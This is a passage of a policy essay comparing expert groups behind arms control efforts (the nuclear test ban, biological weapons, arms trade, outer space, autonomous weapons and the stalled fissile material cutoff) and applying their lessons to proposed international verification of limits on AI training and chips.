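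Krepon, who had no such connection, offered the most interesting evidence in its favour. He thought the group's meetings had made Pakistan feel obliged to engage more seriously in parallel discussions at the Conference, and he cited Akram's detailed proposals of June 2014 as an example of how useful such discussions could be. The timing fits, though Pakistan might have presented the proposals anyway.

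The claim that the groups preserved expertise is harder to judge. They gave officials from 25 countries a reason to study the subject, but governments did not always send the same people. Mexico had three different experts over the first group's four sessions, and Australia, Hungary and South Korea each changed theirs once. These changes would have made it harder to build lasting expertise or personal trust.

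In a reply to Meyer's article, Tariq Rauf argued that both reports merely reflected wide differences and that many states did not find a selected group of 25 credible. But the two groups met for only 12 weeks in total. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on a good account of the technical options, as long as nobody mistakes it for progress towards an agreement.

### Would another forum work?

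Pakistan denies that the forum is the problem. Its mission to the UN in Geneva argues in *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* that a "procedural fix for a substantive security problem" cannot break the deadlock. On this view, new working methods for diplomats would not change what their governments think they need for their security.

The usual reply to Pakistan is that it could raise its security concerns during negotiations. In the 2010 debate, the Conference's secretary-general, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, said he could not see how adopting a programme of work could harm any country's security when members had not even reached the first article of a treaty. Germany's ambassador, Helmut Hoffmann, recalled the four-power talks on Berlin, which he said would have achieved nothing if the parties had insisted on resolving all their objections first.

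Akram said that Pakistan needed to know in advance what it would be negotiating. In 2011 he added that the talks would not last long, because the major powers had already decided to exclude stocks. Pakistan may also have reasoned that a veto is more reliable at the start of negotiations than at the end. When India objected to the test-ban treaty in 1996, supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly. Supporters of a cutoff treaty could do the same, but only if the Conference had first produced a text.

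Supporters could also start negotiations elsewhere. Meyer preferred talks set up by the General Assembly, where no single state would have a veto. Berger had already warned in 2012 that the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons could then outvote the few that would have to change their behaviour. Requiring consensus would reassure those few, she argued, but it would also let any participant block the result. She pointed to the UN arms trade conference of July 2012, where about 150 governments each had an effective veto and the talks ended without agreement.

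Berger also doubted that willing governments could negotiate a cutoff outside the UN, as others had done with the landmine ban. The landmine treaty was mainly a humanitarian commitment, with little emphasis on inspections, and many countries that made landmines did not join. A cutoff would depend on verification inside the countries most likely to stay out.

Pakistan would almost certainly be one of them. The Express Tribune's *UN conference on disarmament* (2011) reported that Pakistan threatened in July 2011 to boycott any talks outside the Conference. Another reader who replied to Meyer warned that such talks would produce a treaty "by the non-possessors and for the non-possessors" of nuclear material.

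A cutoff is meant to stop new production, and by that measure Pakistan is one of the few countries that matter. Its absence would also give India a strong reason to stay out. Some participants in the Ottawa roundtable thought a treaty without Pakistan would still be worthwhile, because Pakistan's share of the world's fissile material is small. Its 3.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2014 would be about a quarter of one per cent of the world total for 2025.

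The other proposal is to start with the states that have such material. Meyer suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers, or a larger group of states with fissile material or the plants to make it, could open their own talks. Berger favoured talks among the five, India and Pakistan. She thought private meetings would let them speak frankly and make it harder for China to stay silent, and that an invitation might appeal to Pakistan as a sign of equal status. By early 2013 she believed that such talks were under way and included Pakistan, but according to the Ottawa summary the group had never met, and no treaty resulted.

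Akram had called it "presumptuous" for the nuclear-armed states to settle the matter for everyone else. But he did not object to the five turning their existing halts into a treaty among themselves, and said India was welcome to join them. This looks like the most realistic way around Pakistan's veto, though China would have to commit to a halt it has so far refused even to declare.

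## When has expert work helped to produce other treaties?

Expert groups have contributed to at least two arms treaties. Seismologists spent nearly two decades designing and testing a network that could detect underground nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests incorporated much of their work. The experts who studied an arms trade treaty in 2008 agreed on very little, but governments still adopted one five years later. Expert work on biological weapons led to negotiations that failed, and work on weapons in space has led mainly to more discussion.

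### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

A treaty of 1963 had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Opponents of extending the ban underground argued that nobody could verify it, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake. Experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 had discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, but nobody built it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an Italian seismologist's account of the later work, describes how two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left another expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments.

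In July 1976 the forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up a group of seismologists, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks, non-nuclear and non-aligned states insisted on the group, partly to answer the claim that underground tests could not be verified. Experts from 27 countries, including India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, attended at least one of its first four sessions. China had joined by 1986. The seismologists worked inside the negotiating forum, whereas the General Assembly created both cutoff groups outside it, over Pakistan's objections.

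The group had to specify a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data. Each station would routinely send a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. The experts then tried this out around the world, mostly on natural earthquakes:

- In 1984 they exchanged the short measurements, mainly over the communications network that weather services use.
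- In 1991 they added full recordings and used faster links. Across these two trials, up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.
- In January 1995 they began full operation of their most ambitious trial, which ran until 2000 and used a prototype of a single international data centre.

The trials let the group revise its design. It proposed several data centres in 1987 and tested the idea in 1991, but then switched to a single centre. Communications technology also improved while the experts worked. In the 1970s they had planned around telex lines carrying 80 bits per second, and by 1991 they were exchanging 3.1 megabytes a day.

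None of this got negotiations started. From 1981, the United States opposed a negotiating mandate, and Johnson attributes the eventual change to politics. Protests in Kazakhstan and a failing economy helped push Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to halt tests. France announced its own halt in April 1992. Later that year, the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. The moratorium also stopped British tests, because Britain tested in Nevada. It continued because Bill Clinton was elected, and the nuclear powers wanted something to show other countries before the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiations on a test ban opened in January 1994.

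### What the negotiators took from the seismologists

Under the negotiating mandate, as the Acronym Institute reproduces it, diplomats were to take the seismologists' work into account. Two months into the talks, the seismologists' group sent them the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). Some of its members also joined the negotiations. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976, coordinated the design of the monitoring system.

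Under Marshall, the experts considered seven detection technologies and drew up six options, based on explosions of three sizes. Negotiators chose to design the system around an explosion of one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT). Johnson credits Marshall with explaining each option's cost and policy implications, so that delegations with few scientists felt able to decide. The study of inspection models that the cutoff treaty's preparatory group recommended in 2018 could help delegations in the same way.

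Frode Ringdal, the seismic group's first scientific secretary, called seismic monitoring the best developed of the four technologies in the planned system and gave the group much of the credit (Ringdal 1996). But negotiators also agreed on networks to detect airborne radioactivity, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, none of which had been through two decades of international trials as seismic monitoring had. The seismologists probably saved the negotiators time and gave them a model for the other networks, but a treaty might have been possible without their work.

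Expertise mattered less in other parts of verification. The United States wanted inspectors to reach a suspicious site quickly, while China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted procedural hurdles to protect their military secrets. In August 1996 the United States and China agreed that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection, and the other delegations accepted this.

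The monitoring network also became part of a dispute over which states had to join before the treaty could take effect. China, Russia and the United Kingdom wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to be among them. In May 1996 the chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed requiring ratification by every state that would host a main seismic station or a radioactivity laboratory, including India. India had attended the seismic group's first session, and an Indian diplomat had overseen the seismic part of the talks in 1994, but on 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network. Ramaker then replaced the list with one of 44 states that had nuclear reactors and belonged to the Conference, which also included India.

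### How the test ban got past India

India said that it would not sign a treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and that it would block this treaty if Indian ratification remained a condition for entry into force. In August it vetoed the text in the negotiating committee. With Iran's support, it then stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a procedural report that left out the treaty.

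On 22 August, moments before the Conference's last meeting on the subject closed, the Belgian ambassador asked, during a speech of thanks, that the treaty text become an official Conference document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia could then attach the document to a General Assembly resolution. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which ended India's plans to amend the text. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

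The vote bypassed India's veto in the Conference, but the list of 44 states that had to ratify the treaty gave India another one. As of October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures but was still not in force, because nine of the listed states had not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The number was also nine at the end of 2008. Johnson believes that none of the states demanding a strict rule would have rejected the treaty over a somewhat looser one, but negotiators left the question until too late. Negotiators of a cutoff treaty would also have to choose which states must ratify it before it takes effect.

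The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring system already operates provisionally. In 2006, when the system was 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test. But inspectors cannot visit suspicious sites until the treaty is in force, and the system may miss very small explosions or be unable to identify them. The United States has accused China of carrying out such an explosion in June 2020, though the seismic data are inconclusive. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

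### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In September 1991 its members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible ways of verifying it "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Any member could take part. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, under Tibor Tóth of Hungary.

VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to interviews and sampling inside laboratories. The experts assessed each one against the same criteria, including cost, effect on commercial secrets and whether it could distinguish banned activities from permitted ones. They also examined five combinations of measures, but stressed that they were not proposing any of them as an inspection system because that was outside their mandate. They agreed that no single measure could show whether a country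 was complying, but that some would help to strengthen the convention, a conclusion that a government could accept without accepting any particular inspection.

The experts could also draw on two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by the United Kingdom at a pilot plant for pharmaceuticals. The three governments reported that the access given to inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. But the group could not settle which organisms and quantities a verification system should cover, and many of its measures depended on agreed lists.

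Biologists also had a harder problem than seismologists. Distant instruments can detect an underground explosion, whereas much of the equipment for making a vaccine could also make a weapon. Verifying a cutoff falls between the two in difficulty, because enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve civilian and military purposes, but inspectors can at least measure what comes out of them.

VEREX had an advantage over the cutoff groups because no single country could block the next step. A conference on its report would take place if a majority of the convention's members wanted one. The members held that conference in 1994 and created a negotiating group. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, covered a compliance system that could include the measures VEREX had evaluated.

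Those negotiations seemed to be going well. In their paper *Article IX*, written during the talks, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims saw "a clear political will" to finish before a review conference in 2001. That year the United States rejected both the draft protocol and the format of the talks. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau note in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that the United States had openly criticised the draft, but that few states expected it to go so far.

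American experts joined the consensus on the VEREX report in 1993, under President Clinton. A senior arms control official headed their delegation, according to a US government summary published by FAS (1993). But the administration of Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, was not bound by the report. Supporters did not take the draft protocol to the General Assembly, and a treaty without the United States would have had far less value. Two decades later, UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022) still discussed whether verification might return.

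### The arms trade treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets common rules for exporting conventional weapons. For example, a government must refuse a sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide. Seven governments began the process at the General Assembly in 2006, after a campaign by Nobel peace laureates and civil society groups. The United States cast the only vote against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*.

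In 2008 experts from 28 countries, including nearly all the major arms exporters, met three times to consider whether an arms trade treaty was feasible, what it should cover and what it might contain. They adopted a report by consensus, but the Small Arms Survey (2009) found that they had not reached even tentative conclusions on those questions. A working group open to all UN members met in 2009 and made no recommendations either.

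The Assembly nevertheless decided that December to hold a negotiating conference in 2012. The main political change was that the Obama administration had dropped its predecessor's opposition, on condition that the conference worked by consensus. Arms Control Law's *The ATT* (2012) argues that some governments accepted this rule because they expected only a few hostile states, such as Iran, North Korea or Syria, to object. Supporters could then have taken the text to the General Assembly, as happened with the test ban.

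But on the last day of the conference, in July 2012, the United States itself asked for more time. Campaigners quoted in Eureka Street said that Russia, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela did the same. Arms Control Law said that "the wrong government" had blocked the treaty.

That December the Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, with the July text as its starting point. It kept the consensus rule but told the conference president to report back as soon as possible after the talks. The president was Peter Woolcott of Australia, who joined the expert group on the cutoff treaty the following year. In *Arms Trade Treaty*, his account for the UN, Woolcott calls the reporting requirement an "off-ramp" because it let delegations legitimately take the text to the Assembly if consensus failed.

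On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Kenya and 11 other states, now including the United States, had a resolution ready to send the treaty to the Assembly, according to Reaching Critical Will (2013). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 countries, and it took effect on 24 December 2014, 90 days after the fiftieth ratified.

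A cutoff treaty would be harder to achieve by this route. A government can apply stricter rules to its own arms exports even if other exporters do not, and the Arms Trade Treaty relies on national records and reports, with no international inspectors. Stopping plutonium production while a rival continues is much riskier. The Arms Trade Treaty could go ahead even though China, India and Russia abstained in the 2013 vote, but a cutoff without them would leave out three of the countries whose production it most needs to limit.

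### Two space groups with almost the same mandate

In December 2017 the General Assembly created an expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space, using much of the wording it had used a year earlier for the cutoff treaty's preparatory group. As before, up to 25 states would meet for four weeks in Geneva, under the same rules, to recommend "substantial elements" of a legally binding agreement.

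The vote was 108 to 5, with 47 abstentions, so this group had far less support than the cutoff group. The group's chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, told governments in the United Nations' *First Committee 11th meeting* (2018) that three of the five opponents had sent experts anyway. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all took part.

Patriota circulated a grid for the experts to fill in. For each threat, such as lasers aimed at satellites or the jamming of their signals, an expert could suggest a rule and a way to check it. The grid was much like the cutoff group's menu, but the space experts could not agree on a report, though they considered several drafts before their last session ended in March 2019. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures* (2019) contains a short account of the meetings and a summary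 that Patriota gave in a personal capacity halfway through. It does not identify who objected to the drafts.

The Assembly later created another group with nearly the same instructions. Its 24 members again included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and this time also Israel. Its chair, Bassem Hassan, had been Egypt's expert in the 2018–19 group. After two sessions and two extra rounds of online consultations, the members adopted a report by consensus on 16 August 2024. In the report, reprinted in WFUNA's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (2026), they offered a "non-exhaustive" set of possible treaty elements and recommended that governments study these further and take account of two working groups that the Assembly had already set up.

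Relations between Russia and the United States were hardly better in 2024 than in 2019, so a friendlier political climate is a poor explanation for the different results. The later report may have required less of the group's members. The mandate cannot explain the difference, because its wording barely changed. Canada and its partners probably could not have changed the outcome much by refining the cutoff groups' instructions.

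Pakistan's membership of both space groups also casts doubt on some of its complaints about the cutoff. It had criticised the preparatory group for its limited membership and "divisive genesis", yet the 2018–19 space group was the same size and was created by a much more divided vote. Pakistan was presumably more comfortable with the treaty the space experts were discussing.

### The cases side by side

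| Expert work | Did the likely blockers take part? | Working system or options? | Was there a way round a veto? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic group, from 1976 | yes, including India | a tested monitoring network | yes, improvised in 1996 | treaty adopted in 1996 but not in force |
| VEREX, 1992–93 | yes, including the United States | 21 assessed measures and some trial inspections | only for calling a conference on the report | negotiations failed in 2001 |
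| Arms trade group, 2008 | nearly all major exporters did | neither; a report with few conclusions | yes, planned before the 2013 conference | treaty in force since 2014 |
| Space group, 2018–19 | yes | options discussed, but no agreed report | no | another expert group |
| Space group, 2023–24 | yes | a list of possible elements | no | further discussion |
| Cutoff group, 2014–15 | China and India did; Pakistan and Israel did not | a list of options | no, because there was no negotiated text | no negotiations |
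| Cutoff preparatory group, 2017–18 | China and India did; Pakistan and Israel did not | a menu of options | no, for the same reason | no negotiations |

Including likely opponents in the expert work seems to have helped less than one might expect. India worked with the seismologists and then vetoed the test-ban treaty. The United States accepted the VEREX report and later rejected the protocol that grew out of it. Pakistan's absence made the cutoff reports less informative, but these cases give little reason to think that its presence would have led to negotiations.

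Only the seismologists built a working system, and they had the unusual advantages of being able to practise on earthquakes and to use stations that countries already ran for scientific reasons. A similar programme for a cutoff treaty might test the proposed methods for measuring naval fuel and dating uranium particles. The most useful trials would require a government to open a military site, but experts could do some of the work at civilian plants or with mock-ups. The programme would give future negotiators more than another list of options, but it would not oblige anyone to use the results, as the fate of the Trilateral Initiative on weapon plutonium shows.

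A vote in the General Assembly rescued both treaties in the table, but in each case the Assembly had a complete text that the objectors had helped to negotiate. Supporters of a cutoff have several drafts but no negotiated text. They could copy the "off-ramp" of 2013 by having the Assembly call a conference that works by consensus and reports back to it. But China and Pakistan would recognise the plan immediately and might stay away.

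### Does political will explain everything?

These few cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expert work. The one group that built a working system also benefited from the end of the Cold War. The selection of cases may also be biased, since expert groups that didn't lead to a treaty are easier to forget.

Political will could produce both the expert work and the treaty. Governments that want an agreement are likely to send good people, pay for trials and then negotiate seriously, while those that do not may send a diplomat to repeat the national position. Useful expert work would then tend to come before successful treaties even if it contributed nothing to them.

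From 1981 until the early 1990s the United States opposed test-ban negotiations, but the seismologists kept working and carried out two global trials. This suggests that good technical work can continue for years without political will but does little to create it. In the arms trade talks, by contrast, governments began negotiating after their experts had agreed on almost nothing. Expert work therefore seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a treaty. The better argument for expert work is that it helps governments get a more reliable treaty sooner once they want one. The test ban supports this, but it is a single example.

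Political will is also an unreliable explanation, because it is hard to recognise in advance. Well-informed observers thought they saw it in the biological weapons talks shortly before the United States abandoned them. If analysts recognise it only after a treaty succeeds, they can use it to explain any outcome but not to predict one. They would do better to look for changes that anyone can see at the time, such as a halt in testing or a government dropping its opposition to talks, as the United States did on the test ban and the arms trade.

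By that standard, the cutoff has had some of the policy changes that the test ban had. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all declared that they no longer produce material for weapons. Pakistan, which is blocking the talks, has not changed its position, but it could do so without stopping production. China kept testing nuclear weapons while it negotiated the test ban, and carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, six weeks before the General Assembly adopted the treaty.

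## What do proposals for limits on AI take from this experience?

Several groups want technical work on limiting AI to begin before governments agree to any limits. They mostly ask for inspection tools, whereas the cutoff groups produced lists of treaty options. The closest existing counterpart to the cutoff groups is an expert group on autonomous weapons. When the parties to its parent convention met in November 2026 to decide what should follow the group's work, the consensus rule again prevented treaty negotiations.

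### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

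The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter does not describe the tools, specify a date or danger level at which governments should use them, or cite any treaty. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, considers these omissions good drafting. People who disagree about whether to slow AI down can still agree to prepare for a slowdown. Canada won support for the first cutoff group in a similar way, by promising that the experts would not negotiate, though the letter's signatories do not make that comparison.

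Some signatories were more specific. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted companies to disclose more about their training runs and internal use of AI, and governments to build the capacity for verifiable international agreements.

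The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, turned the request into tasks for particular institutions. It recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity for verification. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 meeting to start gaining time for work on controlling AI.

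### A draft agreement and its precedents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, had already gone much further in November 2025, when its researchers published the full text of a model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

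The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It measures computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | banned above 10²⁴ operations; inspectors must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ |
| Further training of existing models | banned above 10²³ operations |
| Groups of chips | any group more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility |
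| Inventory | each country locates, lists and moves these chips within 120 days, then updates the list every 90 days |

Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. At first they would need physical access to the chips, because current chips have few built-in features for remote checks. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would reduce the need for inspections and make it possible to permit more uses of the chips. Engineers could start developing these mechanisms without a treaty.

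The draft cites precedents article by article. For numerical limits, it cites the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. For its training limit, which is below what some developers already use, it cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made navies scrap existing ships. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is its model for exchanging the locations of declared assets, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is its model for challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues also cite a protocol banning blinding laser weapons as an example of governments acting early against a new technology.

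The MIRI draft acknowledges that precedents show such measures are politically possible, but not that they would work for AI. Even the claim of political possibility needs some caution, because the precedents for the limits on training and chips are all agreements that governments concluded. For the fissile material cutoff, experts worked out broadly similar inspections, but governments never negotiated. Applying that experience to the MIRI draft is therefore an inference, and it concerns the draft's main worry, which is getting governments to negotiate. The draft concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows.

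### Verification research and the UN's scientific panel

Other researchers are working on verification without proposing a complete treaty. In April 2025, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rival countries could safely share, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Several of them work at Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

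*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, followed in November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It draws on past cooperation between countries and discusses how to turn broad AI safety goals into specific, checkable claims. It compares three approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both would trust. The researchers consider some of the mechanisms much less mature than others, and think that finding practical ones will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

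*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay responding to the open letter, argues that verification technology made possible extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development. Verification was essential to several agreements, but Russia and the United States never used the plutonium checks developed in the Trilateral Initiative.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, without prescribing policy. The members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for governments, so they can probably be franker than the cutoff experts were. Their purpose also differs from that of the cutoff groups, since they assess research and do not design inspections or treaty articles.

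The diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill has worked on both fissile material and AI. He was India's expert in the 2014–15 cutoff group, chaired the autonomous weapons group in 2017 and 2018, and became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. His career shows that some people carried experience from one subject to the other, but it is not evidence that the AI proposals copied the cutoff groups.

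### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In December 2016 they created a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human stepping in. Unlike the cutoff groups, this group was open to every party.

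In 2023 the parties asked the group of experts on autonomous weapons to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The mandate resembles the preparatory group's task of recommending "substantial elements" of a cutoff treaty. But the autonomous weapons experts worked from a single "rolling text" that their chair revised between sessions, while the cutoff experts kept a list of options. In September 2026 the autonomous weapons experts adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a binding treaty.

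The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide the next step. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the middle of the week, equal to about three-quarters of the number of parties.

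Løvold recorded how the proposed task changed as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
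| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The final decision gives the parties until 2028 to draft, by consensus, an instrument that may or may not bind them. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Iran's ambassador had said something similar about the cutoff in 2009, though he did not block the decision.

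The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted it five years later. But that committee had both a clear instruction to produce a treaty and the option of voting if consensus failed, and the autonomous weapons talks have neither.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Some negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing. Compared with the American proposal, it has a shorter deadline and keeps binding rules possible.

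The autonomous weapons group's experience weakens two explanations for why the cutoff stalled: that there was a menu of options rather than a single text, and that key governments were absent. The group had a single text and open membership, yet it also failed to bring about negotiations. Opponents took part throughout and used their veto at the end. Pakistan, the main obstacle to a cutoff, has long favoured binding rules on autonomous weapons, and told delegates that the conference's decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Governments' attitudes to a stalled forum seem to depend largely on whether they want the treaty.

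### Options or working tools

The AI proposals have one clear advantage over the cutoff reports, which is that engineers can build and test the measures in them. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban also built and tested their design, and negotiators adopted much of it.

Researchers could begin testing AI verification in ordinary commercial data centres. One team could train a model while a second team, with only the information an inspector would have, tried to work out whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues treat that distinction as the starting point for monitoring chips. A company could volunteer for such a trial without revealing military secrets, whereas tests of the cutoff's hardest problems, such as measuring the uranium in a submarine core, would need a navy's permission.

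Both sides also have to trust a monitoring tool. China would have little reason to trust a device that American engineers had designed alone, and the United States would presumably distrust a Chinese one. The joint development that Shih and colleagues discuss may therefore matter more than how sophisticated any particular device is. The open letter asks for an international effort, which could include joint development, but it addresses only the US government.

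### Would the states that matter take part?

An AI agreement could start with fewer governments than a cutoff treaty. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first two members of an executive council, and each can veto its decisions. In the Conference on Disarmament, all 65 members have a veto.

A pause agreed only between the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in most other states. That may be optimistic, since years of American pressure have not persuaded Pakistan to accept a cutoff.

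The draft also changes the effect of a veto. When a member blocks the Conference, every state remains free to produce weapon material. Under the draft, a monitored training run cannot start unless both countries' inspectors approve it, which removes some of the reward for obstruction. However, either government could still keep an outdated limit in force by refusing to agree to a change. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

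The United States and China have at least begun to arrange a dialogue on AI, which came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while the United States had issued no parallel statement. Asia Society also warned that rivalry over chips, military uses and commercial advantage would make each side suspicious of the other's intentions.

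Many of those asking for groundwork on AI limits would be subject to any resulting limits themselves, which is a promising difference from the cutoff. Most states that vote for a cutoff have already given up making nuclear weapons, so it would change little for them. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 1,095 signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4 per cent of the three companies' estimated combined workforce. But they signed a request for tools and did not promise that their companies would slow down.

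### Existing chips and models

The dispute over whether a cutoff should cover existing stocks has a close counterpart in AI. A rule covering only newly made chips would be easier to agree on, and some proposals leave out existing chips. Supporters can argue that manufacturers will soon make so many new chips that the old ones will hardly matter. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

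Even a small gap in the inventory could matter. Suppose a country has chips equivalent to a million H100s and its inventory misses 1 per cent of them. If networked and run at half their rated speed, the missing 10,000 chips would perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit, in a little over two days.

The 2.4 tonnes missing from the American plutonium accounts pose a similar problem, but chips should be easier to account for. Inspectors can count chips and record their serial numbers, whereas every measurement of plutonium in a processing plant has some error. A gap in a chip inventory would therefore more often mean that somebody had failed to report chips. Chips also become obsolete within years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last.

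Existing AI models are a harder problem than surplus plutonium, which a government can hand over. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. They had published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of them, and a government cannot recall files that people around the world have downloaded. The draft therefore lets people continue to use existing models and restricts only how much further training they can do.

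Models that companies have kept private would lead to a complaint much like Pakistan's. If both countries stopped training on the same day, whichever had the better unreleased models would keep its advantage, and the other government could object that the agreement locked in that gap. The leader might also object, and Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. So, as with India and Pakistan, each government might believe that the other had the better deal.

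### How quickly the technology outdates a report

The physics of plutonium has not changed since the first cutoff group met, so its report is still largely usable. An AI report would age much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate:

- A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²³ in a year's time.
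- After two years it will need 1.1 × 10²³, and after four years 1.2 × 10²².
- After about 4.2 years it will need only 10²², so a developer could train it without reporting it to anyone.

The two cutoff groups took almost exactly that long, from the first meeting in spring 2014 to the last in June 2018. If AI experts recommended the MIRI thresholds at the start of a similar process, a model banned under them would need no approval by the end. Progress is also uneven. The same researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing.

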